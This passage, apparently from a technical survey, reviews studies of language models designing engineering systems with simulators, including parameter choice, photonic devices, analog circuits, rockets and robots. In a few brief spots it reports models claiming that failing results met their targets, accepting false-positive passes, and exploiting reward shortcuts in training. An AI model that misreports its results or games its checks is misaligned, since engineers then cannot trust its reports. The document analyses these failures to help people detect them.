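Further training can replace one learned default with another, because it rewards a model for matching common cases, as pretraining does. Text in a prompt has a similar but temporary effect, since an example keeps influencing the design until it is finished. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) likens this to fixation in people. When a model lists ideas for fitness products, an early idea about tracking progress may lead to more ideas about tracking. The heat pump runs and the five-transistor example that misled o4-mini are more direct evidence than this analogy.

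The earlier odds calculation shows how a correct example can mislead. Two independent cues had lowered the odds that the problem was the familiar one to 0.4 to 1, a probability of 29%. Suppose the engineer now adds a worked solution to the familiar problem, and that such a solution is ten times as likely to accompany the familiar problem as the unfamiliar one. The odds rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, so the example more than cancels one of the two cues even if every line of it is correct.

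### Choosing examples

An example should, above all, share the problem's decisive condition, even if it looks different in other ways. For the runaway plant, a worked controller for another unstable machine is a better example than one for a stable plant with nearly the same formula.

If no such example exists, the engineer can show two cases that differ only in the decisive condition and explain why their solutions differ. For another unstable plant, the two cases could be 1/(s+1) with a controller that cancels its pole, and 1/(s−1) with the controller 5 + 4/s. Without the explanation, the model could copy either solution. This advice follows from how the error arises, but none of these studies tested it on designs.

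Each example should also state what it assumes and what to do when the assumption fails, as Li, Liu and colleagues recommend for skills. Where possible, an expert should describe the requirements the result must meet and how to check it, and leave the method open. Jiang and colleagues draw this lesson from *Buildrix*, though they call their findings preliminary. An expert who does give a method can ask the agent to look for a pattern in the remaining errors, which is how the eleven runs found the low-temperature mode.

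An engineer can ask for one design before showing any examples, to see what the model does unaided. Removing examples once the model has results to work from may also help, because in SimulCost worked examples improved first guesses but hurt the later search.

The most reliable way to check whether an example helps is to run the task several times with it and several times without it, and compare the designs in the simulator. If the example helps, the engineer can change a detail in it that is irrelevant to the new case, such as a dimension, and run the task again. If the design changes to match, the model is copying the example, and the engineer needs to check the design's other features one by one.

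## Feedback from simulations when choosing single parameters

Unlike documents and examples, intermediate feedback reaches a model after it has proposed a design. In EngDesign's ten-round experiment, the effect of feedback was hard to separate from that of extra attempts, and each design had many interacting parts. Choosing a single simulator setting is easier to study. *SimulCost*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares a model's first guess at a setting, its choice after seeing results, and a simple scan.

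### One guess, ten trials or a scan

The main results cover eleven simulators of fluids, heat, solids and plasmas. Each task fixes the physical situation and every setting but one, such as the spacing of the grid on which the simulator computes temperatures. A finer grid is more accurate but takes more computing. The amount of computing is measured in operations, for example grid points multiplied by the number of sweeps over them, so the figures don't depend on the computer. Results for a twelfth simulator are reported separately because it could only be timed with a clock.

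The model had one guess in 2,643 tasks and could run the simulator up to ten times in 2,304 tasks. After each simulator run, it received the amount of computation used so far and how much the result changed when the simulator repeated the calculation with a finer setting. If the change is small, further refinement should make little difference. Each task had a low, medium or high accuracy requirement.

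The scan needs no judgement. It starts with a coarse value and refines it by a fixed ratio, for instance by halving the grid spacing, until two successive runs agree closely enough. For settings where finer is not always better, it tries evenly spaced values across the range. The researchers kept only tasks that the scan could solve, which biases the comparison somewhat in its favour.

| Model | Success with one guess | Success with up to ten trials | Cost of successful trials (scan = 1) |
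|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 80.8% | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.5% | 77.1% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 44.8% | 70.6% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.3% | 67.7% | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.7% | 66.1% | 2.7 |

The conference's own listing of *SimulCost* gives slightly different figures, from an earlier version with 13 simulators.

Trials helped most when the requirement was strict. When the required accuracy rose from low to high, average success with one guess fell from 64% to 39%, while success with trials fell only from 73% to 71%. A loose requirement accepts a wide range of values, so a conventional guess is often acceptable.

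Accuracy also depended on the kind of setting. Nearly every simulator has a grid spacing, a time step or a stopping tolerance, and the models guessed these correctly 56% to 59% of the time. They guessed settings specific to one kind of solver correctly only 33% of the time, but running trials raised this to 61%, the largest gain of any group. Some of these solver-specific settings appeared only in the one-guess tasks, so part of the gain may come from the difference in tasks. Still, the result suggests that measurements can partly make up for a poor learned default.

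The cost column leaves out failed runs. With those included, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B cost 0.91 and 0.98 times as much as the scan, and Llama 3 cost 2.89 times as much. The small savings from the first two models don't make up for failing on a quarter or a third of the tasks.

### Eight runs on a heated plate

In one published log, a model wasted the feedback from its simulations. The task was to find the steady temperatures in a square plate with its edges held at fixed temperatures. The model had to choose a grid spacing that brought the error down to 0.0003.

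| Run | Grid spacing | Error | Cost (millions of operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.00494 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.001285 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.000856 | 4.63 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.000307 | 9.54 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.000359 | 10.47 |
| 6 | 0.023 | 0.000548 | 12.53 |
| 7 | 0.0245 | 0.000308 | 9.54 |
| 8 | 0.0248 | 0.000307 | 9.54 |

The model then stopped, stating that 0.000307 met the limit of 0.0003.

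The model had enough information after the first four runs to choose a better value. Halving the parameter from 0.1 to 0.05 and again to 0.025 had cut the error to about a quarter each time, so another halving, to 0.0125, should have brought it to about 0.00008. Instead, the model made four tiny adjustments, which used 42 million of the 57 million operations and improved nothing.

Three of the eight runs were the same simulation. The plate is one unit wide and the solver divides it into a whole number of intervals, so spacings of 0.025, 0.0248 and 0.0245 all give 40 intervals. The identical amounts of computation confirm this. The errors at 0.024 and 0.023 probably rose because those spacings don't divide the plate evenly. An engineer who saw exactly the same amount of computation each time would have reason to ask whether changing the spacing had any effect.

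The same figures help explain why a scan is so hard to beat. Each halving of the spacing makes a run about 13 times as expensive. Halving from 0.1 down to 0.0125 would cost about 140 million operations, 93% of them in the last run. A model that guessed 0.0125 straight away would therefore save only 7%, while one that guessed half that spacing, to be safe, would pay roughly 13 times as much as it needed to. (The scan would also have cost more than the model's 57 million, but it would have produced an answer.)

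### Learned defaults and other failures

Specialists read the models' reasoning and the simulation logs and found five recurring patterns. They classify the plate example as *blind exploration*. The pattern closest to misapplied knowledge is *prior bias*, in which a model gives the same value whatever the conditions.

The main example is β, a setting that controls how much two solvers smooth sharp fronts in a flow, such as shock waves. Smoothing is strongest at β = 1. In 134 tasks that allowed one guess at β, Llama 3 chose 1.5 every time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it 117 times (87%), while the scan gave 1.0 in 87% of the tasks. The models explained their choice by calling 1.5 "moderate" or "common", which describes the default but not the flow. Llama 3 also chose 0.5 in 97% of its cases for k, a setting that blends two ways of estimating values between grid points.

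A default value chosen without regard to a task's conditions can still pass. The paper prints six models' answers to one β task. All six chose 1.5, and all six runs passed the check. In five of them k was −1. The formula printed for the other solver multiplies the term containing β by 1 + k, which is zero when k is −1. If both solvers use that formula, β had no effect in those five runs, and any value would have passed. The counts are good evidence that the models ignored the conditions, but they don't show how many tasks failed as a result.

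A conservative strategy passes the check but wastes computation. On the twelfth simulator, which simulates a laser striking a target, one language model chose 1,000 particles per grid cell "as it provides a good balance" between accuracy and computation. That was 100 times the value found by the scan, and the run used 200 times as much computation as necessary.

In *instruction misunderstanding*, the model finds an adequate answer but keeps searching. One model's first flow simulation, with a grid resolution of 20, passed. The model then doubled the resolution five times, until the last run broke down. In total, the runs used about 15,000 times as much computation as the first one. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for the "optimal parameter" as well as low computation. An engineer should state what counts as good enough and tell the model to stop there.

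False positives are the most worrying pattern for a reader of designs, because the feedback itself is misleading. In the heated-plate problem, one model had to choose the tolerance at which the solver stops sweeping over the grid. It chose 0.1, and the solver stopped after one sweep. The check repeated the calculation with a tolerance ten times tighter, but that run also stopped after one sweep and gave an identical result, so the simulator reported zero error and a pass. After one sweep, only the points next to the edges could have changed, and the rest of the plate still held the starting guess. The model accepted the result even though the feedback also showed that the solver had made only one sweep.

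A simulator's report should therefore include such counts alongside the pass mark, and the prompt can include an instruction to treat a perfect score on the first try as a warning. The specialists did not publish how often each of the five patterns occurred, so the study does not show which precaution would prevent the most failures.

### Worked examples and longer reasoning

Claude 3.7 Sonnet received records of earlier runs on five of the simulators, each listing the settings and whether the run had passed. With one guess, three versions of these records raised its success rate from 47% to between 64% and 75%. With up to ten trials, the same records lowered its success rate from 64% to between 46% and 53%.

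Records that mixed all three accuracy levels produced the largest gain when the model had one guess, with success on 75% of tasks, and the largest loss when it had ten trials, with success on 46%. The researchers attribute this to the examples usefully narrowing the first guess but then keeping the search near the values shown. The prompts may also have contributed, because the instructions in the trial version were to start with a fairly coarse value and refine it, which fits poorly with examples of values that already work.

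More reasoning made no clear difference. Averaged over the three accuracy levels, GPT-5's success rate with one guess was 61% at minimal reasoning effort and 63% at high effort. With trials, the rates were 84% at minimal effort and 81% at high effort.

Two of GPT-5's answers suggest why. The task was to choose a time step, expressed as the fraction of a grid cell that the fastest wave may cross in one step. GPT-5 chose 0.4 at minimal effort and 0.3 at high effort. At high effort, it correctly recognized that the other settings reduced the solver to a simpler method, but then chose a conventional round number without deriving it from the problem.

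### When a default saves money

Learned defaults also have an advantage over Bayesian optimisation, a widely used search method that fits a statistical curve to the results so far, then tests the value that looks most promising or most uncertain. Language models tend to start near values that people commonly use, while Bayesian optimisation uses no knowledge of physics and often starts at the extremes of the range. If it starts with the finest grid, that run may well pass, but it also takes the most computation.

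At low accuracy, the models scored 2.13 for cost-efficiency and Bayesian optimisation scored 1.05, where 1 matches the scan and higher is better. Most of that difference comes from the heated-plate simulator, where the models scored 16.81 and Bayesian optimisation scored 6.13. Without it, the averages are about 0.66 and 0.55, so the models keep a modest lead but neither method beats the scan. At high accuracy, both methods scored 0.71, though the models succeeded more often (73% against 63%).

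So a model's guess is reasonable for a quick preview with a loose requirement. For a strict requirement on one setting, the researchers recommend that the model call a scanning program instead of adjusting the value by its own reasoning.

The scan's starting point also matters. When the researchers let a model pick the starting value and a program continue from there, success rose by 8.6 points, but the computation required roughly doubled because the starting values were too cautious. In one task, the model started with a time-step setting of 0.10 when about 0.50 would have been enough, and the search used 13.8 times as much computation as it should have. Starting the scan with a coarse setting avoids this, whatever the model suggests. *CAED-Agent* describes another remedy, which uses a fast approximate model to estimate the cost-efficiency of each proposal before running the full simulator.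 In three simulation cases, this method outperformed both Bayesian optimisation and language models alone.

### Newer models and more than one setting

The five models tested in *SimulCost* date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer ones. Their only tool was the simulator. Several studies from 2026 give current models better tools and more settings to choose. Extra settings make a scan a less practical alternative to using a model, because the scan tries every combination of values. With 20 possible values per setting, scanning one setting takes 20 runs and scanning three takes 8,000.

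*NextEval* (Chen, Cui et al., 2026) let GPT-6.1 Sol choose, configure and switch between numerical search methods to find the lowest value of a mathematical function. The function had up to five variables, and the model could use at most 50 evaluations per variable. On a scale where 0.5 is a tie with COBYQA, an established search program, the model scored 0.72 with medium reasoning and 0.74 with high reasoning, a difference within the margin of error. The best of twelve other conventional methods, which included Bayesian optimisation, scored 0.61.

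A fixed textbook rule for using the same methods scored 0.60, so much of the gain came from the model's decisions. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna did not clearly beat that rule on these problems. Chen and colleagues also tested 45 agents that had to write their own search code. Only one was ahead of COBYQA after ten evaluations per variable, but 22 were clearly ahead by the end. An engineer whose simulator takes a day per run may never run enough evaluations for such agents to do well.

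GPT-6.1 Sol also relied on learned defaults here, and they helped. It sometimes tried a simple point, such as zero for every variable. In one group of 18 problems, 16 had their solution at such a point, and the model tried it in 77% to 86% of cases, so Chen and colleagues set that group aside. On the other groups, the model still outperformed the textbook rule when they excluded every problem in which it had tried such a point. Guessing zero works well for published test functions but is unlikely to give the best dimensions for a new device.

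Results on real simulators are encouraging but harder to interpret. In *Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations*, Tirapongprasert and Ho (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to adjust 12 settings until a simulated universe had the same clustering of matter as a target. Across 20 experiments, the model needed a median of 8.5 runs, compared with 17.5 for Bayesian optimisation. But the model also had the simulator's source code, a free approximate simulator and a written guide linking each kind of mismatch to the settings most likely to cause it. Bayesian optimisation had none of these, and Tirapongprasert and Ho did not test them separately, so the saving may come more from the guide or the free simulator than from how the model used the results of its runs.

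The model usually changed only two to five of the 12 settings. That was enough to match the target, because different combinations of settings can produce the same clustering. For the same reason, some settings ended up further from their true values than they started. An engineer who needs the true values, for instance to predict how a device will behave under other conditions, has to check the settings against a second kind of measurement.

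Other comparisons of agents with conventional methods have had mixed results. In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026), agents beat the best numerical methods in four of five fields, including chip design and database tuning. *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026) reports that an agent calibrated a health-economics model in 16 runs, while a modern form of Bayesian optimisation took 110, though the agent needed more computing time between runs. But in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026), conventional methods did better at tuning the training of a small language model, even when agents running Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro could edit the training code. The agents had trouble keeping track of the results of earlier trials. A hybrid of a language model and a conventional method did best.

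## Feedback from simulations when designing whole devices

A model that only chooses settings works from someone else's design, but a model designing a whole device must also choose the parts and how they connect. A simulator helps less with that choice because it measures only how the current design performs. The model can spend hours improving a poor concept without learning that another would do far better.

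### Errors of value, structure and assumption

An *error of value* is a wrong number in a sound arrangement, such as a heater width that is too small. An *error of structure* is an arrangement that no choice of numbers can fix, such as the controller that cancels the runaway plant's unstable pole. An *error of assumption* is a mistake in how the designer calculates or simulates the device, such as leaving out the heat that flows between neighbouring parts. If the simulator also leaves out that heat, a bad design can pass the simulation.

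| Error | Typical sign | Feedback that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The result improves as one number changes | The measured distance from the target after each change |
| Structure | Tuning stops helping before the design reaches the target | A different structure, tuned with equal care, or a test that removes one effect at a time |
| Assumption | Often none, until someone compares the result with something independent | A fuller simulation, a second method of calculation, or a known device |

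Kharel, Khavasi and colleagues (2026) give examples of all three in *Autonomous agentic design for photonics*. They work at Flexcompute, which sells the simulator they used. Photonic chips guide light along thin strips called waveguides, and some of the light escapes where a strip bends sharply. An agent running Claude Opus 4.7 had 50 simulations to improve a right-angle bend with a radius of 12 micrometres.

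The starting design, a circular arc, let through 89.96% of the light. The agent replaced it with a curve that tightens gradually, which raised the figure to 92.73%. It then tried shifting the middle of the bend outwards, which failed, and inwards, which gave 96.02%. Adjusting this shift together with the width of the strip brought the figure to 97.51%. Most of the improvement came from changing the shape of the curve, which an agent restricted to circular arcs could not have done. Whether a change counts as adjusting a value or changing the structure therefore depends partly on what the engineer allows the agent to vary.

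In another task, the agent designed a metal electrode that carries a microwave signal. It tried five families of shapes over 45 rounds, moving to a new one when its log showed that the current one had stopped improving. It expected that packing the metal teeth closer together would raise the capacitance, but the simulations showed that neighbouring teeth shield one another, so it made the teeth longer instead. The simulator could expose this mistake because it modelled the shielding. The final electrode lost much less of the signal, although its impedance reached only 43 to 44 ohms against a target of 50.

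A new structure can look worse than an old one because nobody has tuned it yet. *SAFTAC*, the study that trained a model on simulated analog circuits, deals with this by running Bayesian optimisation on the component sizes of each proposed circuit before judging it. An engineer comparing two concepts should likewise do some tuning on each first.

The errors of assumption arose when the agent tried to reproduce a published modulator, a device that encodes an electrical signal in light. At 30 GHz, the agent's simulation gave an impedance of about 15 ohms, compared with about 48 ohms in the publication. The simulation had settled on the wrong wave pattern, and the agent had counted part of the device's capacitance twice. If the agent had tuned the device's dimensions to match the published impedance, it would have fitted the design to a faulty simulation.

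The agent identified both causes in its journal, but an engineer had to build the corrected set-up and make three other changes that the agent had not found. The agent then produced nine designs without further help. Published figures had exposed the errors, but a new kind of device has none. Its designer can still run the same set-up on the nearest known device first, which would catch at least the errors common to both simulations.

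### Twenty-six photonic devices

A company's demonstrations on problems it chose don't show how often such agents succeed. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test with 26 photonic tasks. In 16 open tasks, the agent has to develop a design from a specification, and in the other ten it has to rebuild a device described in a published paper. Nearly all the open tasks combine optics with electricity and heat.

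On the open tasks, the agent had two hours and up to 40 *probes*, or trial evaluations of a design. Each probe showed whether the design broke any rules and, if it didn't, how well it performed. A separate program then rebuilt the submitted design and measured it again, ignoring any results the agent had reported.

A *valid* design satisfies the hard constraints, such as minimum widths, correct wiring and safe temperatures. To *pass*, a valid design must also come within 5% of every performance target. Each design gets a score from 0 to 1, with 0 for an invalid design and 0.5 for one that matches a reference value. The table shows five of the 11 combinations of model and agent software.

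| Model | Mean score, all 26 tasks | Valid designs, 16 open tasks | Passes, 16 open tasks | Passes, 10 rebuilding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.474 | 16 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.397 | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.395 | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.321 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.151 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Three models tied for the best pass rate, 5 of 26 tasks (19.2%). GPT-6 Astra produced a design that obeyed the rules for each of the 16 open tasks, but only two of those designs performed well enough to meet their targets.

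The targets may explain some of these failures. For each open task, experts built a design that satisfied the hard constraints, but Momeni and colleagues do not report that any of these designs met every performance target. Some combinations of targets may therefore be very hard or impossible to reach. This explanation is weaker for the ten rebuilding tasks, of which no model passed more than three, because their targets come largely from devices in the literature.

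One rebuilding task shows how much feedback can improve a design once its structure is known. Gemini 4 Argon had to reproduce a splitter that divides light evenly between two outputs over a wide range of wavelengths. A paper supplied the concept, so the agent only had to find better values for its parameters. The evaluator divided each of three errors by its limit and reported the largest result, so a score below 1 met the specification. The agent's first trial, based on the paper's geometry, scored 0.819. Changing the shape of a taper worsened the score to 1.033, but later adjustments lowered it to 0.786, 0.622 and finally 0.418.

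### Separating four wavelengths

GPT-6 Astra did well on an open task to design a device that receives light on one waveguide and sends each of four wavelengths to its own output. The wavelengths are 1303, 1305, 1307 and 1309 nanometres, so neighbouring channels differ by only about 0.15%.

The device picks out each wavelength with a pair of tiny rings. Light builds up in a ring only if a whole number of wavelengths fits around it. Light of the right wavelength passes from the main waveguide into the first ring, then into the second, and leaves through that wavelength's output. Each ring has an electrical heater, because warming the material changes the wavelength that fits. Every heater carries a fixed current of 7.5 milliamperes, and every ring has to stay within 5 degrees of 300 kelvin (about 27 °C).

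The agent worked towards a lower value of an objective that adds up errors in wavelength, bandwidth, temperature and other properties. Momeni and colleagues published extracts from its log, which show these main steps:

1. The first simulations showed overheating. The agent widened the heaters from 3.3 micrometres to between 5.4 and 6.6. A wider strip of the same length and thickness has less resistance, so at a fixed current the new heaters would give off only 50% to 61% as much heat.
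2. The agent tried heaters that form a closed loop, to warm each ring more evenly, and adjusted how strongly the rings exchange light with each other and with the waveguides.
3. The sixth probe was the first to satisfy every hard constraint. The objective was 2.584.
4. The device still let through unwanted wavelengths, because each ring responds to a whole series of them. The agent gave the two rings in a pair unequal radii. If one ring responds every 10 nanometres and the other every 11, for example, both respond together only every 110. By the eighth probe, the objective had fallen to 0.944.
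5. Further changes brought it to 0.315 at the sixteenth probe. A last trial made the result worse, so the agent kept the earlier design, and the final grading gave the same value.

The feedback worked well here because it located the faults. Overheating suggests a problem with the heaters, and an extra peak in the output suggests a problem with the rings. The task also specified the paired rings, so the agent did not have to come up with the idea. The final design scored 0.846, but Momeni and colleagues do not say whether it was one of the two that met all their targets.

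A single run can misrepresent a model's ability. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the same task three times with the same agent software and scored 0.133, 0.080 and 0.343. In one run with different agent software, it scored 0.802. An engineer who gets a poor design from one run should start again at least once before concluding that the model can't do the job.

### Larger budgets and mistakes during the work

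Momeni and colleagues also gave GLM 5.3 Flash, one of the weaker models, four hours and 60 probes on the 16 open tasks instead of two hours and 40 probes. Its mean score rose from 0.098 to 0.150, and it produced valid designs for six tasks instead of three.

Two tasks accounted for most of the improvement, and each task had only one run per budget, so the improvement may be partly due to chance. The number of probes was apparently not the main limit. On average, the model used 13 of its 40 probes under the smaller budget and 21 of its 60 under the larger one. One of the tasks was a bend with the same radius and width as the one in the Flexcompute study. With the larger budget, the model used 60 probes on this bend instead of 5 but scored lower. The experiment provides little evidence about the strongest models, which already produce valid designs and might use extra time to improve them.

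The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol check the logs of 89 runs, 54 of them on open tasks, for 14 kinds of mistake. It could not see the final grade or which model had produced the log. Nobody checked its judgements against those of human reviewers, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

The reviewing model found incompatible physical assumptions in 33% of GLM 5.3 Flash's reviewed runs on open tasks, which is about four runs, since only 13 were reviewed. This category covers calculations based on a physical relation, unit convention or range of conditions that does not fit the task, so it is close to a misapplied pattern.

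Inadequate validation appeared in half of Gemini 4 Argon's 14 reviewed runs. In one, the agent was designing an optical circuit with many heaters. It calibrated the heating in isolation and called the result exact, but the evaluator modelled 30 heated zones together, including *crosstalk*, the heat that reaches neighbouring parts. Suppose each heater warms its own zone by 10 degrees and each of the other 29 by 0.2 degrees. With all the heaters on, every zone warms by 15.8 degrees, and a calibration done one heater at a time misses 5.8 of them. The agent's probes failed earlier checks and never reached the one that used this model, so how the mistake affected the final design is unknown.

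In another run, GLM 5.3 Flash found that it had used the wrong sign for a phase, which describes the timing of a light wave. It calculated the corrected control settings but kept generating them with the original method, so the correction never reached the design. An engineer can catch this kind of error by comparing the submitted file with the last correction in the log.

Such mistakes do not fully explain the low pass rate. The reviewer found that Claude Opus 5.5 violated an instruction or constraint in 75% of its open runs, compared with 9% for GPT-6 Astra, yet both passed two open tasks. Of the 24 reviewed rebuilding runs that failed to beat the published device, the reviewer found nothing wrong with 21 apart from violated instructions. Many agents seem to have worked sensibly and still not found a good enough design.

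### Successes with analog circuits

No model in EngDesign produced a passing analog circuit, even after ten rounds of feedback. Recent agents have done much better, at least when the circuit's connections are already fixed. *CRAFT* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four such circuits and asked them to choose the component sizes. The largest has 37 transistors, 53 adjustable values and 20 performance requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 met every requirement in all 20 runs, five per circuit. The older Opus 5 did so in 13 runs and Sonnet 5 in 4.

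Four conventional optimisation programs, each testing up to 1,000 candidates per run, found no passing design when they started from scratch, but two of them succeeded in 18 of 32 runs that started from a slightly altered passing design. This suggests that the programs mainly lacked a good starting point, which the agent could work out from its knowledge of circuits.

The kind of feedback also mattered. During design, the agent consulted tables of how each type of transistor behaves instead of running a full circuit simulator. It could plan the voltages and currents first and then look up the transistor width that would carry each current. The lookup tool also reported how close each transistor was to leaving its proper operating range. On the largest circuit, the agent succeeded within an hour in all ten runs with the tables, compared with six of ten with the full simulator. The median time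 was 28 minutes with the tables and 58 with the simulator. The full simulator still checked every final design.

In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) gave agents more of the work, including the chip's physical layout. One task was a converter that uses a bank of capacitors to turn a voltage into an 11-bit number. Claude Sonnet 5.5 received a reference design without its final layout. The required signal quality was 60 decibels. Claude's circuit reached 66.0 before layout but only 57.7 after it, a loss of more than one bit of precision.

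The agent had arranged the capacitors in a standard symmetrical pattern that cancels gradual variations across the chip. It then removed unwanted electrical effects from the simulation one kind at a time and found that only one kind caused the loss of quality. Some capacitors had longer wires than others, and stray coupling from these wires distorted the capacitors' relative sizes. The standard pattern does not account for wiring that affects capacitors unequally. Moving the capacitors into concentric rings made the coupling more even and restored the quality to 63.6 decibels. A different model, Gemini 4 Neon, ran into the same problem while designing a 13-bit converter from scratch.

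Before this diagnosis, the agent had reported a quality of 66.99 decibels for the laid-out circuit. The program that converts a layout into a circuit had treated coupling between wires as coupling to electrical ground, so the simulation left out the harmful effect. Rerunning that simulation would have repeated the mistake. A corrected conversion gave the true figure of 57.67 decibels.

The agent spent 18.9 hours on the converter, far longer than the two hours allowed in *PhysDesignBench*, and had standard instructions to look for faults at set points in the work. Either the extra time or the instructions could explain part of the better result. No one has manufactured these circuits, and the simulations of the converter left out random differences between components.

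### Rockets tuned by simulation

The circuits in *CRAFT* show that a strong model can find good values for a fixed structure. An earlier study, *LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025), tested whether language models could learn from results as well as a person does. In one task, they designed a model rocket to reach a height of 3,048 metres (10,000 feet). In the other, the rocket had to land at a point about 5.7 kilometres from the launch site. The language models chose a motor, materials, dimensions, fins, parachutes and launch angle. After each simulated flight, they received the results and all their previous designs.

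| Designer | Best score, target height | Best score, precise landing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | about 69 | 71.78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.73 | about 69 |
| One experienced student-rocketry competitor | 76.57 | 91.60 |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 79.98 | 95.6 |

On the first task, the general models usually began with better designs than the human expert, but the expert improved faster, raising their score from 44.27 to 76.57 in about five attempts. Claude levelled off just below the expert's score, even with 30 attempts. On the landing task, the expert was about 20 points ahead of the best general model. If the whole gap came from landing accuracy, where one point is worth about 75 metres, the model's rocket landed about 1.5 kilometres further from the target than the expert's.

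Part of the models' improvement came from having several attempts. On the landing task, o1 averaged 31.21 on single attempts, and its best of ten independent attempts scored 60.11. Its best score with feedback was 71.78, but that was the best of three runs, so the feedback itself probably added less than 12 points.

These models are old now, and the rocket's general form was fixed, so the study mainly tested how well they chose values. The scoring also gave partial credit to designs that violated a hard constraint. In the height task, a rocket that broke up in flight lost only 10 points out of 100. An engineer who gives a model a score to maximise should give any such design zero, or the model may choose a cheaper rocket that breaks up.

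### Training on simulator rewards

The small model in the table is Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters. Feedback in a prompt affects only the current conversation, but reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The training program has the model propose several designs for the same task, simulates each one and turns the results into rewards. It then adjusts the model to make designs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

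On the landing task, the average reward rose from 0.02 to about 0.94 over 84 rounds of training, and the best rocket landed within 12 metres of its target. Simonds estimates that the model needed about 3,000 simulations to overtake the expert, who had ten attempts. Simonds does not report a test with a different target or wind, so the result shows that this training can find an excellent design for a known task, but not that the model became better at designing rockets in general.

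*OceanCoder*, which trains models to write simulations for ocean engineering, uses four reward levels. A program earns 0 if it fails the basic code checks, 0.1 if it passes them but does not run properly, 0.4 if it runs but fails an engineering check, and 1 if it passes everything. If a group of four programs earns one reward of each kind, the average is 0.375. The program that earned 0.4 is slightly above average, so training makes programs like it a little more likely. This helps a model that can't yet write a working program, but it also slightly reinforces faulty designs.

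If every design in a group earns the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. One remedy, described in *SciDesignBench* (2026), is to first generate many designs, keep those that score well in the simulator and train the model to produce similar ones. Reinforcement learning begins once the model can write designs in the correct format with plausible values.

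Simulator rewards can also reinforce a wrong assumption. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) rewards a model if its answer is within 5% of the simulated value. In one of its problems, a block and a wedge move relative to each other. A model may wrongly treat them as a single object and still get the right number. It then earns the same reward as it would for correct reasoning, so training makes the shortcut more likely on later problems, including those where it fails. Adding variants in which the shortcut and the full calculation give clearly different answers would remove the shortcut's advantage.

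## Dividing the work between the model, the solver and the engineer

The agents in the photonics and circuit studies both chose a design and decided how to respond to its measurements. A model that does both jobs can make an important choice by learned default without anyone noticing, because the choice appears only as one number in a long file. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the model a narrower job and leaving the rest to people or to programs with fixed rules.

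### Writing the formulas before choosing the design

In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for formulas instead of a finished robot design. The formulas make up an *engineering model*, which defines how the parts relate, which parts fit together, what the robot must achieve and what makes one design better than another. One rule for a small wheeled robot is that the target speed must not exceed the motor's revolutions per second times the wheel's diameter times π. A motor that turns five times a second with a 6-centimetre wheel gives 0.94 metres per second, which meets a target of 0.9 but not 1.

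A designer reads the formulas, corrects them and adds missing rules, such as requiring the wheel to fit the motor's shaft. An *optimiser*, a program that searches for the best designs under stated rules, then picks parts from catalogues. A cheaper robot may carry less, so the optimiser returns a *Pareto front*, a set of designs that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

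Wilhelm and colleagues tried this on a four-rotor drone and a robot that follows a line on the floor. The catalogues allowed more than 77 billion combinations of parts for the drone and 21 trillion for the robot. The objectives for both were low cost, high speed and a large payload.

For comparison, GPT-5.5 also chose parts directly from the same catalogues, without the engineering model or the optimiser. It made five attempts at each objective for each robot, 30 designs in all. None could pass the finished engineering model. Twenty-three broke at least one rule, and the other seven used parts for which the catalogue lacked a necessary figure. For the drone, the missing figure was often the motor's continuous power, the power it can sustain throughout a flight. Peak power is easy to substitute, but a motor can deliver it only briefly.

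The comparison is somewhat unfair to direct generation, because GPT-5.5 had not seen the rules used to judge its designs. An independent expert also wrote an engineering model for the line follower, and only 29 of the 69 designs on the expert's Pareto front satisfied the rules that GPT-5.5 had helped to write. Only 7 of the 34 designs produced with GPT-5.5's rules satisfied the expert's. Some of the 30 failures in direct generation may therefore reflect different assumptions rather than bad engineering, though the expert's designs still passed far more often than the directly generated ones, none of which did.

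Battery life caused the most disagreement between the two engineering models. The expert's model treated all of a battery's listed energy as usable, while the other treated only a fraction of it as usable. Suppose a battery is listed at 10 watt-hours and the robot has to run for an hour. A designer who counts on all 10 will accept a robot that draws 9 watts, but one who counts on only 80% will reject it. Both assumptions are reasonable, and testing the actual battery would show how much energy it can deliver.

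Revising a single engineering model changed the results almost as much. Of 43 designs that an early version rated best, the final version rejected 19 and found a better design than each of the other 24. Between the two versions, the designers added drag at the robot's rear contact point, chose more cautious constants and included earlier physical observations.

### What the optimum guarantees

The optimiser guarantees that each design obeys every stated rule and that no combination in the catalogues beats it on the stated objectives. It doesn't guarantee how the physical robot would perform, and Wilhelm and colleagues do not report building any of the optimised designs.

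Learned defaults can also remain in the formulas. The drone's engineering model assumes, without a source, that 80% of the battery's energy is usable, that hovering is 55% efficient and that the drag coefficient is 1.10. These figures may be sensible, but they are the kind of round numbers a language model gives by default. If the true hovering efficiency were 50%, a drone designed to fly for 10.5 minutes would manage only about 9.5, less than the required 10. Because each constant is stated explicitly, an engineer can rerun the optimiser with slightly higher and lower values. If this changes which parts the optimiser chooses, the constant is worth measuring.

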